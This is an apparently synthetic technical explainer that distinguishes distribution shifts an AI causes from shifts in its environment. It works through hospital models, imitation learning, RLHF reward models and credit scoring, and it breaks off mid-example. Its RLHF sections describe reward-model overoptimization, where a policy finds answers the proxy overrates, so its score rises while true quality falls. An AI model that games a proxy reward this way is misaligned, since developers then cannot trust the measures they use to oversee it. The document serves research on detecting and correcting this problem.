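# Distribution Shifts an AI Causes and Distribution Shifts in Its Environment: Telling Them Apart

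## What the two kinds of distribution shift are

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a machine-learning model and the data it now receives. "Distribution" means how often each kind of case occurs. For example, a crash-prediction model might be trained on summer records that include many dry roads and no snowy ones, but in January the proportions change.

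Snow falls whether or not such a program is running. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) contrasted this kind of shift with one caused by an alarm that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If the alarm works, drivers brake, the predicted crash never happens, and the alarm's later data contain fewer crashes than its training data. The alarm has changed its own data by doing what it was built to do, and Krueger and colleagues stress that a shift of this sort is not bad in itself.

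A distribution shift is exogenous if it would have happened whatever the AI did, like the snow, and self-induced if it would not have happened had the AI behaved differently, like the missing crashes. An AI's behavior depends on its policy, which is the rule that maps what the AI observes to what it does, such as giving a score, issuing a warning or making a move. The policy is usually a trained model. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos et al., 2025) defines the environment as the real world that generates a system's data and that the system's decisions affect.

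The two kinds of shift can look identical to the people who run a system. Monitoring software typically compares recent data with older data and raises an alert when they differ. As Leest and colleagues point out, engineers then know that something changed but not why. The cause matters because the usual remedy, retraining the model on recent data, suits a world that has changed for reasons unrelated to the model and then stays fairly stable. If the model's behaviour changed the data, the retrained model may change them again, and it may be better to change what the model does or what people do with its output.

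### The counterfactual test

Both definitions compare what happened with what would have happened under another policy in the same environment. A before-and-after comparison is easier, but it gives wrong answers whenever the environment also changes on its own.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a small simulated restaurant in which an agent, meaning an AI that acts step by step, can be penalized for a change it didn't cause. The agent has to cross the room while a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who will eat it. The designers subtract points for irreversible changes. If they measure change from the room's starting state, the agent loses points when the customer eats, so it learns to knock the dish off the belt. If they instead measure change from the state the room would be in had the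 agent stood still, the agent loses no points for the meal, because the customer would have eaten anyway, and it leaves the sushi alone.

In a restaurant, the natural comparison is with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but other systems have no obvious way of doing nothing. A recommender system, which chooses the items in a user's feed, has to show something. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a recommender that picks items at random as the comparison, and calls the changes in users' tastes that would occur under it "natural preference shifts". In the paper's simulation, users' tastes drifted in one direction under random recommendations, while recommenders that sought engagement pushed them in the other. A before-and-after chart would understate the influence of those recommenders,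 because part of their effect was to cancel the natural drift. For the same reason, a flat chart can hide a self-induced change and an exogenous change of equal size in opposite directions.

Random recommendation is a debatable choice of baseline. Someone who compares a new recommender with last year's version will get a different answer, and may have good reason to want that one. A claim that an AI caused a shift is therefore incomplete without a stated alternative policy.

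### What changed and who changed it

Statisticians have an older way of sorting distribution shifts, by which part of the data changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of a model's inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each outcome y for a given input, P(y | x), stays the same. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. Neither term specifies a cause, so either shift can be self-induced or exogenous, which makes four combinations. Hospitals provide examples of all four.

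Three examples come from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025). Population ageing is an exogenous shift and, on the simplest reading, a covariate shift, because more elderly patients arrive whatever software the hospital runs, while a given set of symptoms still points to the same illness. A triage model, which ranks patients by urgency, can cause a self-induced covariate shift if it changes the pattern in which patients arrive without changing what their symptoms mean. A readmission model, which estimates the chance that a discharged patient will soon be back, can cause a self-induced concept shift. If staff follow up the patients it marks as high-risk and some of them stay well as a result, the characteristics that used to precede a readmission now precede one less often.

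The Covid-19 pandemic caused an exogenous concept shift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan Hospital used a model from Epic Systems to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, the model produced spurious alerts, and the hospital switched it off in April 2020.

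*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before each health system's first Covid case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. A fixed model's alerts depend only on its inputs, so the jump in alerts means that the inputs changed. These figures alone do not establish a concept shift, in which fever had also come to mean something different. Showing that would require knowing how many of the patients who set off alerts had sepsis.

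Finding out which part of the data changed therefore does not show what caused the change. More elderly patients in a waiting room could mean that the town is ageing or that a triage model has driven younger people elsewhere, and a chart of patients' ages would look the same in both cases. Leest and colleagues propose tracing a shift through a map of causes, from the model's inputs back through the data pipeline to the outside world. At each stage, the analyst tests whether a variable changed because its causes changed or because the way it depends on them changed. If no mapped cause accounts for the shift, the analyst records that its origin cannot be determined.

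### Three routes to a self-induced shift

#### A policy's outputs become another model's inputs

Developers of chatbots often train a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score another model's outputs, and then train the chatbot to earn higher scores. As the chatbot changes, its answers stop resembling the ones that people compared. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse this as covariate shift, in which the reward model receives unfamiliar inputs because the chatbot's policy changed. This can happen even if users' questions and people's preferences stay the same. Because training favors answers that score highly, the new inputs are not a random sample of unfamiliar answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the reward model has to be reliable in the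 regions that optimization leads to.

When models are chained, the result of the counterfactual test depends on which system counts as "the AI". Leest and colleagues describe a company that uses one model to estimate which customers are about to leave and another to rank promotional offers for them. A retention team uses the first model's estimates to decide whom to contact. If the team changes its rule, the ranking model receives a different population of customers. This would have happened whatever rankings the model produced, so the shift is exogenous for the ranking model alone but self-induced for the company's system as a whole. Both descriptions are right, and the engineer who maintains the ranking model needs to know both.

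#### A policy reaches new situations in an unchanged world

In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. If the program steers a car, a small error can bring the car closer to the edge of the road than the expert ever drove. The recordings contain little about how to steer back from there, so the program's next action is more likely to be wrong as well. The road hasn't changed, but the car is now in a position the expert was never in.

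*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) shows how fast such errors can build up. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step in familiar situations, and T the number of steps. If mistakes didn't affect later inputs, the expected number would be Tε. But a mistake at step t can cause mistakes at all T − t + 1 steps from t to the end. Summing over t gives an expected total of at most εT(T + 1)/2, which grows with the square of T. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this bound is about 5 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent.

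Something other than the policy can cause the first deviation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists noisy sensors and delayed control signals among the things that push a learner off the expert's path, and a gust of wind would do the same. What happens next still depends on the policy, because one that could recover would soon return to familiar situations.

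Language models show a related effect, and one experiment applies the counterfactual test to it almost literally. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task never got harder, yet accuracy per turn declined. Two possible explanations were that the transcript was getting longer and that the model was reading its own earlier mistakes and making more like them.

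To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the transcript with ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy. With more errors in the history, accuracy at the same turn fell further. Only this additional loss is self-induced, because the transcript gets longer whatever answers the model gives. Larger models were still affected by past errors, but models that reason at length before answering were not.

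#### A policy changes the world or the people in it

The collision alarm and the readmission model both belong here. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, note that deploying a decision-support tool can change professional practice, and therefore the data that later models learn from. The tool's own users may change. Finlayson and colleagues, for example, describe radiologists who relied too much on a computer aid for reading mammograms and became worse at detecting disease.

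An agent's effects on the world can take time to appear. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and two steps later the vase falls off the end and breaks. If the designers ask only what would have happened had the agent skipped its latest action, the vase still breaks, so the comparison doesn't attribute the damage to the agent. They have to start from the moment the agent put the vase on the belt and compare what happens with and without that action.

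Deployed systems have the same difficulty over longer periods. Fybish and Susnjak observe that the effects of a feedback loop may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, point to theory that accounts for this with "stateful" models, in which today's data depend on earlier deployments as well as the current one. These delayed effects can appear without any update to the model. A lender that leaves its software unchanged from January can still see defaults in the autumn that resulted from its January approvals. An engineer who finds no recent release in the change log may wrongly conclude that the environment caused the shift.

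### Dividing one shift between two causes

Each example so far has had one main cause. Lee and Zrnic observe that in practice a shift is rarely purely self-induced, because markets, seasons and policies keep changing around the model. There is no single answer to how much of a shift each cause accounts for.

Suppose a bank replaces its lending model at about the time the economy turns down. The share of borrowers who default rises from 5% to 9%. Suppose also that someone knows what the share would have been in the two cases that did not occur:

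| | Old economy | New economy |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 7% |
| New model | 6% | 9% |

In the old economy, the new model adds 1 point (6 − 5). Under the old model, the downturn adds 2 points (7 − 5). Together these make 3, but the rise is 4. The remaining point is the interaction between the two changes:

(9 − 5) = (6 − 5) + (7 − 5) + (9 − 6 − 7 + 5) = 1 + 2 + 1

This kind of interaction would arise if the new model approved a group of borrowers, most of whom can repay in good times but fewer in bad times. The extra defaults would occur only with both the new model and the downturn.

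Whether the interaction is attributed to the model or to the economy depends on the baseline. The counterfactual test compares the actual 9% with the 7% the bank would have seen in the new economy with its old model. This makes 2 of the 4 points self-induced and attributes the interaction to the model. An economist who wants to know how much the downturn added, given the model the bank was by then using, compares 9% with 6% and gets 3 points. The two results add up to 5 points, more than the total change of 4, because each includes the interaction.

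Demographers face the same arithmetic when they compare two groups' rates, such as death rates. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting the difference into a part due to the groups' make-up and a part due to different rates among similar people. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) describe two versions of the method in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*. One reports the interaction as a third component. The other eliminates it by measuring each difference against the average of the two groups. In the bank's case, averaging splits the interaction equally, which assigns 1.5 points to the model and 2.5 to the economy, but these figures answer neither the counterfactual question nor the economist's.

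Lee and Zrnic write the mixture of causes as a formula. At time t, the data follow

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

where θ stands for the deployed model, D(θ) for the data that deploying it brings about, P_t for data that the model does not affect, and α_t for the weight of that unaffected part, between 0 and 1. If α_t stays constant there can be no interaction, since replacing the model would add the same number of points to the default rate in either economy. The bank's figures, 1 point in the old economy and 2 in the new, fit the formula only if the downturn also lowered α_t and so made defaults depend more heavily on the lender's model. That is plausible for a bank, but it is a further assumption.

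The larger practical problem is that the bank normally observes only two of the four cells, the 5% and the 9%. It could learn the 7% by using the old model for a randomly chosen share of applicants during the downturn. It could have learned the 6% only by trying the new model before the downturn began. A bank that did neither can still divide up the 4 points, but it has to guess the values in the missing cells.

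### Conflicting terms

The shift an AI causes has no settled name. Krueger and colleagues call it auto-induced, Lee and Zrnic call it endogenous, and *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls it "performative drift", but these terms mean much the same thing. The 2024 paper calls change from any other source "intrinsic drift". "Performative" is the general term in this research for predictions that influence what they predict.

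"Endogenous" is more likely to confuse readers, because some papers on drift use it differently. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) defines endogenous drift as a change in how one variable affects another, regardless of who or what caused the change. It defines exogenous drift as a change in variables that have no causes inside the causal diagram under study. This usage comes from structural causal models, which are diagrams with equations attached. In these models, a variable is endogenous if other variables in the diagram help determine it.

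Barboza and colleagues give the example of a patient who develops resistance to a drug, so that the same dose has less effect. By their definition this is endogenous drift, even if no AI is involved. Now suppose a lender's model drives young applicants away, and age is at the root of the lender's diagram. They would have to class the result as exogenous drift, even though the lender's own model caused it. Their distinction is closer to the one between covariate and concept shift than to the one between self-induced and exogenous shift.

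Barboza et al. and Fybish and Susnjak both use "concept drift" for any change over time in the process that generates the data, so a paper with the phrase in its title may be about covariate shift alone.

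## A language model trained against a reward model

Training a chatbot from human feedback causes a distribution shift that is almost entirely self-induced. Developers can do all the training before the chatbot has any users, with a fixed set of prompts and human judgments, so nothing in the environment changes. The shift still happens, and it can make the chatbot worse while the developers' measure of its quality goes up.

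### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that has learned to predict text, and it usually has three steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example answers to example prompts. We call the resulting policy π₁.

Next, π₁ writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people pick the better answer in each pair. Developers use these choices to train a reward model R, which gives a score to any answer a to a prompt s. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

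P(a preferred to b | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(s, b) − R(s, a)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 points to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible under this formula.

People take no part in the last step. The language model writes an answer, R scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most developers also penalize the model for moving away from π₁, so the quantity they maximize is, on average over answers,

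R(s, a) − λ log(π(a | s) / π₁(a | s))

where π is the policy in training and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The average of that log ratio over the answers π writes is the KL divergence of π from π₁. It is zero if the two policies give every answer the same probability, and it grows as π puts more probability on answers that π₁ seldom wrote. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If π wrote only answers from a group that made up 1% of π₁'s output, and kept their relative frequencies, the KL divergence would be log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

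Developers can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, π₁ writes n answers and the program outputs the one with the highest score. This too amounts to a new policy, whose KL divergence from π₁ is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

### Why the reward model's errors grow

People have compared only the kinds of answer that π₁ tends to write. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use length to illustrate the problem this causes. Suppose the longer of two answers from π₁ is usually better. A reward model can then predict people's choices quite well by scoring longer answers higher. Reinforcement learning makes the answers longer, which improves them at first. Past some length they only become long-winded, but the score keeps rising because the comparisons included no answers that were too long.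 Developers use the term overoptimization for training that continues to raise the reward model's score after true quality has stalled or begun to fall.

Under the counterfactual test, the whole shift is self-induced, because if the developers had left the policy at π₁, the reward model would have kept receiving answers like those it was trained on.

Ackermann and colleagues show that the problem can remain even with unlimited comparisons of π₁'s answers. A reward model of limited size cannot match human preferences everywhere, so the version that fits best on π₁'s answers is generally not the one that fits best on a later policy's answers. The paper illustrates this with a toy task in which an "answer" is a point on a plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. The network ranks points well near the starting policy. As the policy moves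 away, the network's rankings get worse, and the true reward rises for a while and then declines.

Robotics researchers had met the same problem in imitation learning, for example in programs that steer a car. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives two bounds on the learner's extra cost. If ε is the learner's average error rate in the situations the expert visits, its total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. This is about twice the earlier figure of εT(T + 1)/2, which assumed the same chance of a mistake at every step. If only the average is known, the mistakes may all come at the first step, where each can ruin the whole run. In some tasks, the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

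If ε is instead the error rate in the situations that the learner itself gets into, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound comes from considering what happens as control passes from the expert to the learner one step at a time. Each of the T handovers adds at most u times the chance of an error at that step. For T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 3, the first bound is 10 and the second is 0.3. The improvement depends on the expert being able to recover. If one mistake puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the second bound is then no better than the first.

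Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), follows from the second bound. The learner acts, and the researchers record the situations it gets into. The expert then labels each one with the right action, and the researchers add these labels to all the earlier data, retrain the learner and repeat. In their tests on a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, DAgger outperformed earlier methods. Its guarantee assumes that some policy available to the learner copies the expert well across all the collected situations.

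The equivalent for a chatbot is to have people compare answers written by the current policy. A chatbot arguably needs this more than a car does, because the car leaves the expert's path by accident, whereas reinforcement learning searches for high scores, and producing answers that the reward model overrates is an easy way to get them.

### How far training can go

To find when training starts to do harm, researchers need to know the true quality of the answers at every stage, and human judgments are too expensive for that. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, which take very little compute, as the true quality. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models of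 the GPT-3 family against the proxies.

The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score with two formulas:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α describes how much the policy gains from optimization at first, and β describes how quickly the gain wears off. Take α = 1 and β = 0.1 in the best-of-n formula. The slope of the curve is 1 − 0.2d, so the gain peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, or 25 nats of KL divergence. By d = 10 the gain has fallen back to zero, and beyond that the policy is worse than the one the developers started with. These values only illustrate the shape, since reaching 25 nats would mean choosing among roughly 200 billion answers. The same values can't be carried over to the reinforcement-learning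 formula, because its curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, which would put the peak at a d of about 8,100.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so optimization against them could go further before the gold score started to fall. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

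A gap between the proxy score and the gold score can arise without a distribution shift. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, and both follow normal distributions. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for high noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, each extra point of proxy score brings only half a point of gold score on average. But noise of this kind can never make the gold score fall on average as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mostly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. For a developer, a decline in true quality is a better sign of a shift than a proxy score that is too high.

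They also tested the KL penalty and found that, at any given KL divergence, policies trained with it had the same gold score as policies trained without it. The penalty only made training settle closer to the initial policy, much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the algorithm's settings. If it holds generally, the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model is accurate but does not enlarge that region.

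#### The amount of feedback

More comparisons should enlarge it, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much. In September 2026 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K nats, the greatest achievable gain is of the order of

√min(log M, K)

The argument treats answering a prompt as picking from a pool. Each possible answer has a true reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes any given answer relevant with probability p. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt at hand. The data contain no information about the rest, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. At best, then, the policy finds the highest reward among 2pM answers, and the largest of N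 normal draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. There is a separate limit on the policy's movement. However good its information, a policy within K nats of the original can gain at most σ√(2K). The lower of the two limits applies:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a policy that come within a constant factor of this upper limit, so the limit can't be lowered by more than that factor.

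Developers should therefore set the KL budget K near log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in their data unused, and a larger one lets the policy move further than the data can guide it. If p is 0.01, 300,000 comparisons support a budget of log 3,000, or 8.0 nats, and ten times as many support 10.3 nats. More feedback of the same kind has steeply diminishing returns, because the achievable gain grows with the square root of the budget and so rises by only about 13% in this example.

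The ceiling levels off, whereas the curves of Gao and colleagues turn down. These results are compatible because the ceiling applies to a policy that makes the best possible use of the comparisons. A bigger budget would neither help nor harm such a policy. But a real reward model can give high scores to answers that no comparison supports, and a policy with budget left over will find them.

To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and, for each proxy, recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in that score, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the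 labels, the figure for the √log M curve fell to around 95% or 96%.

This is good evidence that the benefit of more feedback grows roughly logarithmically. It is weaker evidence for the square root, because plain log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, at 99.0%, and fitted slightly better with noisy labels. The experiment increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so it cannot separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. No one has yet tested the law with human judges or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

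That last gap limits the law's use for setting a budget. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so 8 nats of one does not correspond to 8 nats of the other. The value of p is also unknown. The law can guide how much to increase a budget that already works when more data arrive.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

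Developers can also try to make the reward model accurate for the answers the policy now writes, instead of limiting how far the policy moves. Ackermann and colleagues do this without new human judgments by importance weighting, which weights each old item by its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. If 90% of the old answers were short and 10% were long, and the new policy writes each kind half the time, each old short answer counts 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56 times, and each old long answer counts 0.5/0.1, or 5 times.

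For comparisons, the weight comes from the probability of the whole record: a prompt s, a winning answer a_w and a losing answer a_l. When policy π writes the answers, that probability is

P(s) × π(a_w | s) × π(a_l | s) × P(a_w preferred to a_l | s)

To get the weight for a later policy π_i, divide its version of this product by the version for π₁. The prompt distribution P(s) appears above and below the line and cancels. So does the human-preference term. What remains is

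w = π_i(a_w | s) π_i(a_l | s) / (π₁(a_w | s) π₁(a_l | s))

If π_i is four times as likely as π₁ to write the winning answer and half as likely to write the losing one, the comparison counts double.

Developers can compute this ratio exactly because they have both policies, and a language model assigns a probability to any answer. This is rare in work on distribution shift, where analysts usually have to estimate an item's probability from samples.

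The two terms cancel only because we assume that prompts and preferences have not changed. If users had begun to ask different questions, a factor P_new(s)/P_old(s) would remain, and no one has a formula for how likely users are to type a given prompt. If people's preferences had changed, the remaining factor would depend on their new preferences, which can be learned only by collecting new judgments. The correction therefore handles only the shift that the policy caused. If a developer applied it after users had changed, the reward model would be fitted to the current policy's answers but to the old questions and preferences.

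The exact weight is hard to use even for the shift it suits. Answers that are likely under the new policy were rare in the old data, so a few comparisons can get nearly all the weight. Ackermann and colleagues reduce this imbalance by raising the weights to the power 0.001, which turns even a weight of e¹⁰⁰ into about 1.1. Comparisons then count almost equally, so the correction they used in practice is much weaker than the one they derived.

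It nevertheless came with a clear improvement. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter language model to summarize Reddit posts and used a gold model to judge the summaries. With ordinary PPO, the model's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, averaged over three runs. With two rounds of reweighting and further training after the first stage, the figure was 73.6%. The gains on a chatbot task were smaller, about 3 or 4 points.

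The method also changes the KL penalty. After each round, the penalty measures distance from the latest policy instead of from π₁, which lets the policy move further in total. Ackermann and colleagues tested this change separately by keeping the original reward model. Ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with the new penalty 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. The new penalty alone produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The reweighted reward model could have added the other 4.2, but this is uncertain because each figure comes from a single run and separate PPO runs differed by a few points. Weakening the ordinary penalty also helped, but less than the full method did.

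### Telling new answers from new questions

Once a chatbot is in use, both kinds of shift can occur together, because the policy and the users may both have changed since people made the comparisons. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, distinguish a prompt shift, in which the questions change, from a response shift, in which the questions stay the same but the answers change. They name model updates as one cause of response shift.

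The way to separate the two is to vary one at a time. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, did so with a reward model that had learned to judge English summaries. They translated the prompts, the answers or both into French, Spanish and German, and measured how often the reward model still agreed with people about which of two summaries was better:

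| | English answers | Translated answers |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 72.3% | 65.7% |
| Translated prompts | 70.3% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. New prompts lowered the reward model's accuracy by 2.0 points, new answers lowered it by 6.6, and both together lowered it by 7.9. The reward model was thus much more sensitive to changes in the answers, which the policy controls in RLHF. It is unclear how far this result carries over to RLHF, because translation is a crude substitute for training. Training moves a policy toward answers that the reward model overrates, which translation does not tend to do.

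Lin and colleagues used more natural shifts to compare ordinary reward models with the implicit ones that result from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on preference comparisons. For a prompt shift, they trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. For a response shift, they kept the prompts and collected new answers from another language model, both before and after that model had further preference training. The implicit reward models did worse under both shifts. Developers who score new answers with a DPO-trained model can therefore expect more errors than with an ordinary reward model, whether the prompts or the responses shift.

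The same two-by-two table would help diagnose problems in a live chatbot. The developers need old and new prompts, each answered by both the old policy and the new one, and people to judge a sample of pairs from each of the four groups. The policy caused the problem if the reward model's accuracy falls mainly on the new policy's answers, and the users caused it if accuracy falls mainly on new prompts. A bank that has replaced its lending model cannot go back and observe the old model's borrowers, but chatbot developers can fill all four cells because they can run the saved old policy on today's prompts.

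Accuracy can also fall because the answers in a pair have become harder to tell apart. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, observe that a policy's answers to the same prompt grow more alike late in training. Developers can check for this by measuring whether people also disagree with one another more often about the new pairs. The table cannot show a change in taste. To detect one, the developers would have to show people some of the old pairs again. If the new choices differ from the recorded ones by more than people normally disagree, either tastes have changed or the new judges are a different sort of people.

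The reward model's confidence is a poor substitute for this work. When LeVine and colleagues slightly distorted answers by inserting, deleting and replacing words, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident on answers slightly different from those it was trained on. Its confidence fell to a suitable level only when the answers were close to nonsense. Given a translated and an untranslated example, a detector based on the reward model's scores would rank them correctly about 73% of the time for answers and 63% for prompts, compared with 50% by chance.

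### Choosing a remedy

A KL limit is the easiest response to a shift in the answers, and it needs no new data, but it does not protect against a shift in the questions. KL divergence compares two policies on the same prompts, so an unchanged policy has a KL divergence of zero on any subject, including one that no comparison covered. A developer who monitored only KL divergence would therefore miss a shift in the questions.

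Collecting fresh labels on the current policy's answers is the counterpart of DAgger, and it corrects the reward model on the kind of answers the policy now gives. Gao and colleagues predicted from their formula that splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model trained for each, would raise the gold score by βd log k. A second round would add 0.69βd, but a fourth would add only 0.29βd.

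Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment, again using a gold model instead of people. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and optimized a policy against it. In the first round, the gold score collapsed at KL divergences above about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, provided the policy restarted from π₁ each round. Improvement flattened after about three rounds, roughly consistent with logarithmic growth, and a little overoptimization remained after four.

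The best results came from pooling the comparisons from all rounds, as DAgger does. Pooling also gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first, so its success does not prove that labels on current answers are better than other labels. The reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions are stronger evidence, because they had no more data than the first-round model and the policies trained against them still avoided the collapse.

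The other choice was which policy each round started from. Restarting from π₁ was the safest. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy could not recover once they had overoptimized, even against a better reward model. Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes that each round continues from the last but moves the policy only a short distance. Wolf and colleagues trained long enough in each round for the policy to overoptimize before the next round began. Developers who want to continue from the latest policy therefore have to stop each round early.

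Repeated labeling is expensive, and so is retraining a reward model at every step. Huang and colleagues instead feed the policy's internal activations into the reward model and retrain only a small part of it. On summarization, this raised the win rate by 6.3%. But the training pairs come from the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest, so the update can keep the reward model up to date with the policy but adds no new information about what people want. Importance weighting has the same limitation.

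If users ask new questions or want different things, developers need recent prompts from users and comparisons by people who hold current preferences. Pooling every comparison ever collected, the best practice for a self-induced shift, can then do harm. It worked for Wolf and colleagues because their gold model's preferences never changed. If real people have come to prefer shorter answers, the old comparisons contradict the new ones, and a reward model trained on the pool will still score longer answers higher. Old comparisons stay useful after a change in the questions, since they are still correct about the questions they cover, but after a change in taste developers should discount or drop them. If users' preferences are a response to the chatbot, even the new data will eventually become outdated.

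## A credit-scoring model whose applicants react to it

A credit-scoring model estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default, and the lender uses the estimate to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. The economy keeps changing while the model affects the people it scores, so the lender can't hold everything else fixed the way a chatbot's developers can when they train its policy.

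Fybish and Susnjak describe several ways a lending model can alter its own future data. The lender learns about repayment only from applicants it approved. If it charges a high interest rate to someone the model rated as risky, the higher payments make default more likely. Applicants may also change their finances, or just their paperwork, to get a better score. Research on such effects is called performative prediction and extends well beyond lending. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a driving route that becomes congested because many drivers trust a prediction that it will be the fastest.

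### The distribution map

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes what happens when a lender keeps retraining its model on people who keep reacting to it. Its central object is the distribution map D, which gives the data distribution D(θ) that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, such as the weights it puts on income and existing debts. In ordinary machine learning, D(θ) is the same for every θ. In this theory D(θ) can vary with θ, but the map D stays fixed over time, so this first version doesn't cover exogenous shifts.

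The sensitivity ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. A map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

The right-hand side contains the ordinary distance between the two sets of parameters. W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. If ε is 0.25 and two models are 1 unit apart, applicants' data under one model differ from their data under the other by at most 0.25 units on average.

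The performative risk PR(θ) is the average loss of model θ on data from D(θ). The lender's choice of θ determines both the predictions and the people on whom the lender tests them.

### Stable models and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the stable model brings about. A lender that retrains a stable model on that data gets the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that the model itself would bring about.

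A one-number example shows that these can differ. Suppose a lender chooses the size θ of a loan scheme, each unit lent earns a return z, and the scheme costs ½θ² to run. The profit is θz − ½θ², so the loss, which is minus the profit, is ½θ² − θz. Suppose also that a larger scheme attracts more reliable borrowers, so that

mean of z = a + εθ, with a = 1 and ε = 0.25

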